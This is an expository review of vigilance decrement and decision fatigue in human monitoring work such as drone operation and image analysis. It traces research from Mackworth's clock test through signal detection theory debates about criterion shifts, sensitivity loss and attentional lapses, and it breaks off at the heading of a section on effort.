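# Vigilance decrement and decision fatigue in drone operators and other monitoring work

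## What are vigilance decrement and decision fatigue?

Vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to miss more rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, the longer they monitor for them. Decision fatigue is a proposed decline in the quality or care of people's decisions after they have already made many. Both ideas matter for jobs in which a person watches a display for hours and has to notice and judge rare but important events, such as baggage screening, air traffic control, security camera monitoring, and the remote operation of unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), or drones. Psychologists have studied vigilance decrement since the 1940s, and few doubt that it occurs in the laboratory. Decision fatigue is a newer idea and much less well established.

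### The radar problem and Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay to find German submarines. A radar observer on board watched a screen for the small "blip" that indicated a submarine. These observers were thoroughly trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they were on watch, according to the book chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues date the request to 1943 in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the aim was to find the best shift length for an airborne radar operator.

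Mackworth built a simple task that reproduced the tedium of watching a radar screen. According to Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, the observer watched a dial with no numbers or marks, on which a black pointer moved 0.3 inch every second. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inch instead. This double jump was the signal, and the observer pressed a key on seeing it. Shalev puts the rate at 12 signals in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements. An alert person could see the jump clearly enough, but it was hard to keep looking for two hours.

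Observers missed markedly more double jumps in the second half hour than in the first, and detection then declined more slowly until the end of the session. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the early loss at about 10 percent. Other laboratories later obtained curves of the same shape. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, reproduces three of them. One falls from near 85 percent of signals detected to about 75, and the other two fall from around 70 percent to slightly above 50. A 1974 analysis by Warren Teichner, which See cites, found that the decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15.

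Shalev's conclusion that people cannot maintain performance over long periods seems too strong for these figures. An observer who catches between half and three quarters of the signals after an hour or two is performing worse but still doing the job. Whether the decline is tolerable depends on the consequences of missing a signal.

Mackworth also varied the conditions, and the results have had as much practical influence as the curve itself. Some participants worked for 30 minutes, rested for 30 and then worked for another 30. According to Shalev, their performance recovered fully after the break. Others watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for it made their performance worse overall, but their detection rose sharply once it came. Another group also watched a second board showing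 an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference.

Feedback also helped. *The vigilance decrement* reports that telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or even eliminate the decline, while urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. This is slightly at odds with the telephone result, since the telephone message also urged observers to do well. Perhaps the interruption helped rather than the words, but the telephone condition combined the two, so their effects can't be separated.

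### What the terms cover

Mackworth described vigilance as "a psychological readiness to perceive and respond" (quoted in Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016, *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*). Later authors have used the word loosely, often as a synonym for alertness or sustained attention. Hemmerich and colleagues propose defining it more narrowly, as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. On their account, a driver on a long, straight, nearly empty highway needs vigilance, while a driver in rush-hour city traffic, where the demands are constant, needs sustained attention.

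The vigilance decrement is a decline in performance, and how bored people feel is not a reliable sign of it. Researchers usually measure it by the share of signals detected, but slower responses can also reveal it. *The vigilance decrement* cites a 1958 experiment in which McCormack found that responses slowed over a session of 40 to 50 minutes. They sped up again after an interruption, and more so after a longer one.

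Most laboratory studies have kept the main features of Mackworth's task, which See lists. The task runs for at least half an hour without a break. The signals are weak, but easy to notice for anyone alerted to them. They are rare and unpredictable, and the observer's actions do not affect how likely they are. Real jobs match this description only in part. Cabrall and colleagues broke the classic experiments down into 18 features and looked for them in 39 publications on driver vigilance. Normal driving tasks shared an average of 36 percent of the features, and the publications left another 46 percent unspecified. The fact that a job involves monitoring is therefore not enough reason to apply results from Mackworth's task to it.

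Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, define decision fatigue as the decline in the quality of a person's decisions after a prolonged period of decision-making. The proposed explanation is that deciding takes effort, long effort becomes unpleasant, and the tired person chooses whatever makes the next decision easier, such as a habitual answer or the safest option. In one of their examples, German car buyers customizing an Audi became more likely to accept the default options after a complex series of choices. In *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue*, hospital doctors told interviewers that a stream of small decisions, such as whether a patient may take a sip of water, often exhausted them more than a few major ones. These interviews are evidence of how the work feels, but whether the decisions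 themselves get worse is disputed. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no sign of decision fatigue in the judgments of Swedish telephone nurses.

Vigilance decrement grows with time spent watching, even when almost nothing happens. Decision fatigue should grow with the number and difficulty of choices, so a busy shift should do more harm than a quiet one of the same length. Researchers also measure the two effects differently. Mackworth knew which pointer movements were double jumps, so he could count the misses exactly. Researchers who study medical advice or court rulings seldom know which decisions were correct, so they often look for a drift toward default or cautious choices, which may be either a mistake or sensible.

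Three other conditions produce similar failures and are easy to confuse with these two.

According to *Auditive beta stimulation as a countermeasure against driver fatigue*, sleepiness depends on lost sleep, poor sleep and the body clock. An operator who starts work at four in the morning after a broken night may miss the first signal, before time on task has any effect.

Passive fatigue is a loss of engagement caused by monotonous work that demands little. A pharmacist in *Subjective Perceptions of Occupational Fatigue in Community Pharmacists* described struggling to stay engaged on slow days and having to "check back in" when a customer arrived. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, treat this state as one possible cause of a loss of vigilance, which experimenters measure as the vigilance decrement. In practice, the cause and the result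 are hard to separate. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, drivers' performance on a detection test began to decline after 40 minutes of automated driving. The paper attributes this to passive fatigue, but a vigilance researcher could fairly call the same decline a vigilance decrement.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives three conditions on which most definitions agree: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than the task requires, and performance suffers as a result. A pilot whose autopilot has worked faultlessly for years may fail to check it even in the first minute of a flight, because those years have built up trust. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance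 Problem* also distinguishes this kind of failure from the decline that comes with time on task.

### Four possible outcomes

Each item an observer judges can have one of four outcomes. In an invented example, an analyst looks through 1,000 aerial images in an hour, and 20 of them contain the type of vehicle the analyst is looking for.

| | Analyst reports a vehicle | Analyst reports nothing | Total |
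|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present | 16 hits | 4 misses | 20 |
| No vehicle present | 49 false alarms | 931 correct rejections | 980 |

The hit rate is the share of real signals that the analyst reports, here 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of non-signals that the analyst wrongly reports, here 49 out of 980, or 5 percent. Researchers need both numbers because the overall share of correct answers is nearly useless when signals are rare. This analyst is right about 947 images in 1,000, while someone who reported nothing would be right about 980 and miss every vehicle. Because signals are rare, only 16 of the analyst's 65 reports are correct, even though the false alarm rate is only 5 percent.

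Suppose that in the next hour, with the same mix of images, the analyst scores 13 hits and 20 false alarms. The hit rate has fallen to 65 percent, which looks like a vigilance decrement. But the false alarm rate has also fallen, to about 2 percent, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that false alarms tend to decline over a watch. The analyst may have become worse at detecting targets, or may just require more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists distinguish these possibilities by measuring sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c).

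### What UAV operators do

A large military UAV usually has a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the camera. Both work at a ground control station that may be thousands of miles from the aircraft, and image analysts at another site often watch the same video. A small drone may need only one person. See divides all monitoring into detecting something, deciding what it means and responding to it. This division is useful for analyzing a UAV mission because the balance between detecting and deciding shifts from one part of the mission to the next.

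In transit, the autopilot follows a planned route to the area of interest and back. The pilot monitors fuel, engine readings, weather, other air traffic and the data link to the aircraft, and makes only occasional decisions, such as whether to divert around a storm. Because nearly all of this work is monitoring, and much of that is monitoring automation, complacency and passive fatigue are at least as likely as a vigilance decrement in the strict sense.

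Surveillance of a single place is the drone work most like Mackworth's clock test. The aircraft circles while the camera stays on a house or a stretch of road, and the crew may wait for hours until a door opens or a car pulls up. The event is rare, comes without warning, and is usually outside the crew's control. Unlike Mackworth's observers, who knew exactly what they were looking for, the crew must watch for anything out of the ordinary, and they can talk to one another. Once somebody appears, the work shifts abruptly from watching to deciding who the person is, what they are carrying, and whether to follow the car or stay with the house. The crew of an armed aircraft may also help decide whether to strike, normally under the authority of a commander elsewhere.

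Checking images involves both monitoring and deciding. Most images contain nothing of interest, as in a vigilance task, but the analyst has to judge each one. Vigilance decrement and decision fatigue would therefore be especially hard to tell apart. An analyst who answers "nothing there" more often as the day goes on might have stopped looking properly, or might be falling back on the easiest answer.

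When one person supervises several vehicles, software does most of the flying and may also propose routes or flag objects in the video. The operator assigns tasks, answers alerts, and approves or rejects what the software proposes. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how automation generally turns an active controller into a passive supervisor of systems that very rarely fail, with only a few critical interventions left to make. The operator monitors between alerts, and each approval is a decision. If three vehicles need attention in the same minute, the problem is overload, nearly the opposite of what Mackworth studied.

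Anyone who schedules such work has to decide how long a watch should last. Mackworth's curve suggests about half an hour, but it comes from lone observers watching for a meaningless signal. The scheduler also has to know when breaks help, and whether a phone call or a change of task would work as well as a real rest. The hardest question is how far an organization can rely on a human monitor at all, particularly when the monitor's job is to catch an automated system's rare failure, which may come five hours into a quiet shift.

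## Do observers see fewer signals as a watch goes on, or only report fewer?

The image analyst in the invented example had fewer hits and fewer false alarms in the second hour than in the first. Researchers can use signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets proposed in 1954, to work out why.

The theory assumes that every image gives the observer some evidence for a vehicle. Images that contain one give more on average, but the amount varies, so the evidence values for the two kinds of image form overlapping bell curves. The observer reports a vehicle whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Sensitivity is the distance between the centers of the curves, and the criterion is the position of the cutoff. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe in *Beyond detection rate* how to tell a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion. A loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms,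 while a stricter criterion lowers both.

### Calculating sensitivity and criterion

The two measures come from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645. In the first hour the analyst's d′ is therefore 0.842 + 1.645, or 2.49, and c is −(0.842 − 1.645)/2, or 0.40. A positive c means the analyst leans toward answering "nothing there", while a c of zero would mean no leaning either way.

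| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Second hour, false alarms fall | 65% | 2% | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Second hour, false alarms stay the same | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 0.63 |

When false alarms fall to 2 percent, d′ barely moves and c doubles. The analyst can still tell vehicles from empty ground about as well as before, but demands more evidence. If false alarms had stayed at 5 percent, the same loss of hits would have meant a real drop in sensitivity. (c rises in that case too, because it measures the cutoff from the midpoint between the curves, and the midpoint shifts when the curves move closer together.)

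Telling the two explanations apart therefore depends on false alarms, which many early researchers hardly looked at. It also takes a lot of data. Three extra misses out of 20 signals could easily be due to chance, so experimenters pool results from many observers.

### The disagreement of 1963

Before the 1960s, researchers who noticed false alarms usually treated them as guesses and lowered the hit rate slightly to allow for lucky ones. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent argued against this at a symposium in 1961, according to *The vigilance decrement*. He and Margaret Gregory had asked observers how confident they were in each report, and signal detection theory fitted the answers better than guessing did. Broadbent suspected that performance falls during a watch because the criterion changes, while d′ stays the same.

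Another participant said that practice from one day to the next raised hits and reduced false alarms, and thought the observers' criteria had become stricter. Broadbent disagreed, because a stricter criterion would have reduced both hits and false alarms. He concluded that practice must have improved sensitivity.

Broadbent and Gregory (1963) concluded from their experiments that observers became more conservative with time on task. However, their observers' hit rate had not fallen, so the study contained no vigilance decrement to explain.

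In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reached the opposite conclusion. Their observers watched a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses. Most versions of the task produced plenty of false alarms, and d′ fell as the watch went on. It fell even when observers had to choose an answer every time, so reluctance to report could not explain the decline.

Broadbent and Gregory ran another test in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the signal was a slightly brighter flash. Observers answered yes or no to every flash and said whether they were sure. Again, d′ held steady. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity might fall only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. *The vigilance decrement* points out that this fits the earlier results poorly, because Mackworth and Taylor had found a decline in both easy and hard versions.

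Better evidence came from Jane Mackworth's later experiments. With brighter flashes as signals, d′ fell when the flashes came quickly and held steady when they came slowly. In 1968 she compared the steadily moving clock with the jumping clock from Norman Mackworth's original research, and d′ fell only with the steadily moving one. The decline that started the field may therefore have had little to do with how well observers could see the double jump.

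John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the evidence twice in the 1970s. The second review added about 30 new applications of the theory, roughly half of them in industry. Swets concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter over time, and that this shift often explained the entire loss of hits. Falls in d′ were less common, and those that were statistically significant were about 20 percent.

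### Fast tasks and remembered standards

Raja Parasuraman sorted published experiments to work out which tasks produce a loss of sensitivity. His classification, which he began with D. R. Davies, used the sense involved, the number of sources to watch, the event rate, and whether the task was simultaneous or successive. In a simultaneous task, the observer can see everything needed for the judgment at once, as when one disk in a row is larger than the others. In a successive task, the observer compares each item with a standard held in memory, such as the usual brightness of a flash. Parasuraman (1979) found losses of sensitivity only where a successive task was combined with a high event rate. Swets counted 24 or more events a minute as a high rate.

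Parasuraman tested the idea with sounds. In the simultaneous task, listeners heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone hidden in some of them. In the successive task, they heard a repeated tone and had to notice when it was slightly louder. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, with the same share of signals at both speeds. Listeners worked for three 15-minute blocks and rated their confidence after every sound. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, almost certainly because the criterion rose, but d′ fell only in the successive task at the faster speed. In a second experiment, with lights, hits fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only in the successive one.

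The result fitted much of the earlier evidence. In Broadbent and Gregory's 1965 experiment, observers had to compare each flash with a remembered standard, but the flashes came only 17 times a minute. In Baddeley and Colquhoun's 1969 experiment, displays came 30 times a minute, but observers could compare the disks within each display. Neither study found a fall in d′.

It is less clear that memory is the reason. Successive tasks also tend to use signals that closely resemble the non-signals, and *The vigilance decrement* suggests that the brain may respond less and less to a sound it has heard hundreds of times. This would weaken the response to a slightly louder version of the same tone, but might not affect the response to a tone hidden in noise.

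A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and three colleagues made sensitivity loss look much more common. It covered 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 separate conditions, and compared sensitivity in the first and last periods of each vigil. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, and the mean effect size was 0.73 (median 0.55). These figures express the fall relative to the leftover variation in the scores, so 0.73 is substantial but does not mean that d′ itself fell by 0.73.

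See and colleagues also found that Parasuraman's two factors were not enough. They added a distinction between sensory tasks, in which the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, and cognitive tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols. The effect of event rate depended on the combination:

| | Sensory task | Cognitive task |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Loss shrinks modestly at higher event rates | Loss grows from near zero to about 0.5 |
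| Successive | Loss grows from near zero to about 1.0 | Loss shrinks modestly at higher event rates |

The bottom left cell shows Parasuraman's result. The other cells are harder to explain, and it isn't obvious why a faster stream of symbols should make one kind of comparison harder to sustain and the other slightly easier. The meta-analysis suggested that an observer's ability to tell signals from non-signals often declines, including in many tasks for which Parasuraman's classification predicts no decline.

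### When there are almost no false alarms

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this conclusion in 2016. They argued that many modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that observers make almost no false alarms. A stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, but when false alarms are already near zero, only hits can fall noticeably. The calculated d′ then drops as if sensitivity had declined, even if only the criterion has changed.

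An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 4 while the criterion rises from 1.0 to 1.5, and each period of the test has 200 non-signals. The hit rate falls from 84 percent to 69. The expected false alarm rate falls from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 4,300, so the observer will probably make no false alarms in either period. Since z(0) is infinite, the researcher has to replace the zero count with a small number, commonly half a false alarm. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.81 to 3.31, although the observer's ability has not changed.

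The problem remains when researchers use A′, another measure of sensitivity that supposedly needs fewer assumptions. McCarley and colleagues showed in simulations in 2021 that A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity is constant. In a large study the same year, Luna and colleagues reported a highly significant fall in A′, but further analysis found it only in participants whose false alarm rate was close to zero from the start.

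Thomson and colleagues supported their argument with an experiment in which participants watched a stream of words for 12 minutes and responded whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, which are unlikely to be mistaken for four-legged animals. For the other group, some words were lures that named animals without four legs, and these were as common as the targets. When the researchers analyzed all the words, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become more conservative. When they compared only targets with lures, where there were enough false alarms to measure, the second group still became more conservative but did not lose sensitivity.

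Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, objected to almost every part of this. Their most technical objection was that signal detection theory usually assumes two kinds of item, signals and non-signals, with one cutoff between them. The lures add a third kind, which makes two cutoffs and three measures of sensitivity possible, so Thomson and colleagues had calculated only part of a more complicated picture. The observers had also spent most of their time reading neutral words. If that work gradually exhausts attention, as some theories propose, leaving those words out of the calculation does not remove their effect.

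They also pointed out that near-zero false alarms distort estimates of the criterion as well as of sensitivity. This is correct, but if neither measure is trustworthy, the data from the older experiments can't show which explanation is right. Fraulini and colleagues accepted that the problem is a real limitation and that criterion shifts occur, but maintained that sensitivity also falls. For this they relied heavily on the 1995 meta-analysis, and many of the studies it covers may have the same problem.

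Their complaint about the length of the task is weak, since they cite an experiment in which sensitivity fell within the first five minutes. Their complaint that participants did it online is stronger. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) notes that an experimenter cannot know whether an online participant is comfortably in bed or sitting in a chaotic lecture. A distracted participant may stop looking at the screen for a while, and the usual formulas cannot account for this.

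### Separating lapses from the other causes

Jerison and Pickett raised this third possibility in 1963. An observer who looks away or daydreams for part of a watch makes fewer reports, both correct and false, even if they see signals just as well and are no stricter about reporting them when they are paying attention.

Suppose the analyst from the first hour, with 80 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms, stops attending for a fifth of the time and reports nothing during those lapses. The hit rate becomes 64 percent and the false alarm rate 4 percent. The formulas give a d′ of 2.11 and a c of 0.70. Someone who saw only these figures would wrongly conclude that the analyst had lost sensitivity and become more conservative.

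More careful arithmetic cannot fix this, because a hit rate and a false alarm rate are only two numbers. An observer's behavior may depend on at least four: sensitivity, criterion, how often attention lapses, and how often the observer guesses "yes" during a lapse. Experimenters can get more information by varying the strength of the signal. They might show pairs of dots with gaps of many different sizes, ask observers to report the wide ones, and plot the share of reports against the size of the gap. The result is usually an S-shaped curve, called a psychometric curve. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, write the probability of a report in a form equivalent to this:

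P(report) = (1 − L) × Φ[(x − k)/s] + L × g

Here x is the strength of the signal and k is the observer's cutoff. The random error in the observer's judgment is s, so a smaller s means better sensitivity. L is the lapse rate, and g is the chance that the observer reports a signal during a lapse. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, the inverse of z.

Each cause changes the curve differently. If the cutoff rises, the curve shifts to the right, because the observer needs a wider gap before reporting one. If sensitivity falls, the curve becomes less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve. An observer who lapses a tenth of the time and never guesses will miss a tenth of even the widest gaps, and neither poor sensitivity nor a high cutoff would explain missing gaps that wide. Guesses raise the bottom of the curve, because the observer sometimes reports a gap when there is none.

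McCarley and Yamani applied this method to 99 young adults in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021). They compared the first and last blocks of a visual task and found evidence for all three explanations. Observers became more conservative, their sensitivity fell, and their attention lapsed more often. At this stage, both sides of the old dispute seemed partly right.

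The next year, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez reanalyzed a much larger data set in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*. The 553 participants had done a different task, in which they had to notice when an arrow appeared slightly above or below its usual position. The criterion and the lapse rate again changed clearly over time, but sensitivity did not. The researchers suggested that McCarley and Yamani's observers had to remember a standard, and that their memory of it had become less exact while their eyesight had not worsened. This is close to Parasuraman's 1979 explanation, although it treats the loss as a failure of memory rather than perception.

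In replications, McCarley, Yamani and their colleagues also found that sensitivity played a smaller role. In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (2021), the statistical evidence was decisive for more lapses, strong for a stricter criterion, and only "anecdotal", the weakest grade, for a loss of sensitivity. In *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, Gyles (2023) also found that as people got used to signals being rare, they became less likely to guess "yes" when their attention had lapsed. In a preregistered study, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) found that criterion shifts and lapses explained most of the decline.

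### Recent tests

*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint, reports an experiment designed to favor a loss of sensitivity. Its 356 participants saw pairs of small marks against moving visual noise, at 40 pairs a minute, and reported those whose separation exceeded a set value. They had to hold a standard in memory and apply it quickly, a combination Parasuraman considered risky. The analysis found decisive evidence that participants adopted a stricter criterion, lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often as the task went on, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalyzed data from an earlier study that had seemed to show such a loss, and traced the result to an error in how its statistical model was set up.

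In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), participants saw a continuous stream of images and had to answer "short" or "long" for each one. Most images stayed on the screen for 1.64 seconds, and a tenth stayed for 2.04. In most vigilance tasks, a lack of response can mean either that the observer saw no signal or that the observer wasn't looking. Requiring an answer every time let the researchers separate the two. Over time, participants answered "long" less often for both kinds of image. The criterion, c, rose, and the change in sensitivity, d′, was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants also failed to answer more often, but this did not account for the change in criterion.

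This task was also fast, at about 36 images a minute, and used a remembered standard. Together with the preprint, the experiment casts serious doubt on the idea that high speed and a memory load reliably reduce sensitivity. On its own, one experiment without a significant fall in d′ would be weak evidence, and this one is a conference poster.

*The vigilance decrement*, published in November 2025, argues that rejecting sensitivity loss altogether is unwarranted and recommends repeating the older classification work with better methods. That seems reasonable, because the curve studies cover only a few kinds of task. But the strongest early result is less secure than it once looked. Mackworth and Taylor found a decline even when observers had to choose an answer every time, which rules out a criterion shift but not lapses, since an observer who wasn't looking would have had to guess. A stricter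 criterion now has the best support as a general cause of the vigilance decrement, with lapses second. Loss of sensitivity may be real in some tasks, but researchers probably overestimated it for decades.

These mechanisms can also change without any visible decline in performance. In the number-monitoring study whose formula appears above, 180 people imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit readings and judged whether the average was suspiciously high. Over 12 minutes, hits and false alarms each fell by only about one percentage point. But in the fitted model, the lapse rate rose from 5 to 7 percent, while the error in people's estimates of the average shrank. People seem to have become better at the task but less consistently attentive, and the two changes partly canceled out. A working shift is much longer than 12 minutes, and practice cannot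 keep compensating indefinitely.

### Why the cause matters

If the criterion has risen, the observer can still detect the signals but needs a reason to report doubtful ones. The criterion may rise because people begin a watch expecting too many signals and gradually adjust. In 1978, A. Craig analyzed 30 published studies and found strong support for this idea. Observers at first made more reports than there were signals, and the excess then shrank. The invented analyst does the same, with 65 reports for 20 vehicles in the first hour and 33 in the second. Adjusting this way is sensible if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. If a miss is far worse, the organization has to make that clear and give feedback that keeps observers willing to report doubtful cases.

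Such an instruction would also produce more false alarms, and how many depends on whether sensitivity has fallen too. With a d′ of 2.44, the analyst could return to an 80 percent hit rate with about 54 false alarms in 980 empty images, not many more than the 49 in the first hour. With a d′ of 2.03, the same hit rate would produce about 115. Somebody has to check all of those reports, so in that case it would make more sense to slow the stream of images or make the targets easier to see. If the problem is that the analyst is forgetting the standard, a reference picture beside the display might be enough.

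None of this would do much about lapses. An analyst who isn't looking for a fifth of the time will miss about a fifth of the vehicles, no matter how clear the picture is or how low the criterion is. The organization would have to interrupt the lapses, record the video for later review, or add a second observer. A second observer helps only if the two people don't lapse at the same moments.

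## Why does attention fail with time on task?

Observers detect fewer signals as a watch goes on because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them and lapse more often. Psychologists disagree about why these changes happen. Some think observers run out of the capacity to attend. Others think they get bored, learn that signals are rare, or conclude, perhaps without noticing, that the task no longer deserves so much effort. The remedy depends on the cause, since observers who have run out of capacity need rest, but those who are holding back might only need feedback or a better reason to try.

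### Resource depletion

The most popular explanation, which Joel Warm and his colleagues developed over several decades, is that attention draws on a limited supply of mental resources, and that telling signals from non-signals without a pause uses up this supply faster than it can recover. If so, harder and faster tasks should produce steeper declines, only rest should restore performance, and monitoring should feel like hard work. Experiments often support the first prediction. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, for example, cites experiments in which performance fell further when observers also had to hold locations in memory. Observers also tend to rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high, although researchers once considered these tasks tedious but undemanding.

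In *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009) looked for physical signs of depletion by using ultrasound to measure how fast blood moves through the main artery on each side of the brain. Active brain tissue produces carbon dioxide, which widens the blood vessels and increases the flow. In the first of their experiments, which Mayleben and colleagues reported in 1998, observers watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. Some looked for pairs with one line slightly taller than the other, while others looked for pairs with both lines taller than usual, so they had to remember the usual height.

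Blood flow slowed as detections fell. It was faster overall in the task that required memory, and faster on the right side of the brain than on the left. Blood flow stayed steady in a comparison group that looked at the same display for 30 minutes with nothing to detect, so the decline comes from doing the task, not just from sitting in front of a screen. But this doesn't show that a supply has run out. Blood flow reflects how hard the brain is working, so it would also slow in someone who was gradually trying less.

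Nobody has established what the supply consists of. One proposal, reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues, is that neurons run short of glucose. But in some studies low blood sugar did not impair sustained attention, and the proposal's defenders have to assume that the brain makes up the difference from stored reserves. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls depletion "at best a qualitative and vague model". Helton and Russell (2015), who defend the theory, concede that resource theorists may have brought some of the criticism on themselves by not specifying which resources they meant.

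This vagueness makes the theory hard to refute. The fast, demanding task in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* should have quickly depleted observers' resources, but it produced more lapses and no loss of sensitivity. The researchers treat this as evidence against depletion, but a defender could answer that low resources cause lapses.

### Underload and mindlessness

Robertson and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite explanation in 1997, that a vigilance task demands too little. Because almost every item calls for the same response, they argued, the observer falls into a routine and withdraws attention from the screen, which they called mindlessness. This explanation implies that monotony makes the decline worse and that a more varied task should reduce it.

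They designed the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) to provoke this state. Digits appear one at a time, and the participant presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Someone responding automatically presses for the 3 as well. *The vigilance decrement* reports that people with traumatic brain injuries made more of these errors than healthy participants. Among the healthy participants, those who made more errors also reported more slips of attention in everyday life.

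Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this idea in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. Sixty-four students acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds they briefly saw a large dot between two small ones, and the part was faulty if one of the small dots was too far out. Half of the students pressed a key for faulty parts, as in an ordinary vigilance task. The others pressed for good parts and held back for faulty ones, as in the SART. If routine responding causes the decline, the SART version should have felt easier and probably produced a steeper decline. But detections fell more steeply in the ordinary version, and the two groups gave almost identical, high workload ratings. Both groups also felt more distressed and less engaged afterward than people who had sorted cards for four minutes.

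This counts against the mindlessness theory, but less decisively than the paper's title suggests. Only 16 people in each group rated their workload, and only once, at the end. Forcing oneself to attend to something dull is hard work, so a high rating doesn't show that the person was attending all the time. The detection scores are also ambiguous. In the SART version, not pressing counted as a detection, so an inspector who stopped paying attention and pressed nothing got credit for catching faulty parts. That group's false alarm rate was about 16 percent, compared with 3 percent in the ordinary version, which suggests that missed key presses were fairly common.

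SART errors also depend on how hard the items are to tell apart. *Natural scene stimuli and lapses of sustained attention* reports that 25 participants did worse on a version with natural scenes than brain-injured patients had done with digits in earlier studies. The 25 participants found the task demanding and were actively engaged in it, so a high SART error rate is weak evidence that someone's mind was idle.

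The underload theory still has some support. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies where people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and others where more varied or engaging tasks improved performance. They also describe an experiment where performance declined under both low and high mental load but held up under a moderate load. That result would reconcile the underload and depletion theories, but it does not always replicate.

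### Mind wandering and loss of control

In the mindlessness theory, attention fades. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* contrasts this with the mind-wandering theory, in which attention moves from the task to unrelated thoughts, so an observer who misses a signal may be thinking hard about something else.

Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave 310 students a ten-minute SART online. The program interrupted them 15 times to ask them to rate where their attention had just been, from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). From the first third of the task to the last, the average rating rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, and a measure of accuracy fell by about 7 percent. Students whose mind wandering increased more tended to lose more accuracy,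 with a correlation of −0.48 between the two changes.

The link is fairly strong, but the average student still reported being close to fully on task at the end. The correlation also can't show that wandering thoughts caused the errors, because fatigue could produce both.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who later disputed the evidence for a loss of sensitivity, made mind wandering part of a broader theory in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015). They assume that the total amount of attention stays constant during a watch, but that the mind wanders by default and keeping it on a task takes executive control, roughly the ability to hold one's thoughts to a chosen goal. On this theory, control weakens as the watch goes on, so the observer gives more attention to other thoughts and less to the display.

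If this is right, executive control should decline along with detection. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* found that it does. But Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between the two declines as fairly small, and cite another study in which control did not decline.

The theory's critics tried to weaken observers' self-control before the watch began. *Does Depleting Self-Control Result in Poorer Vigilance Performance?* reports that this made no significant difference to accuracy or speed and did not steepen the decline, and treats the result as evidence against resource control. But the test only works if earlier acts of self-control weaken later ones, which psychologists dispute. The theory also has a more basic problem, because it gives only a sketchy account of why control would weaken at all. Thomson and colleagues suggest that observers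 adapt to the rarity of signals by watching in less effortful ways.

### Effort and its alternatives

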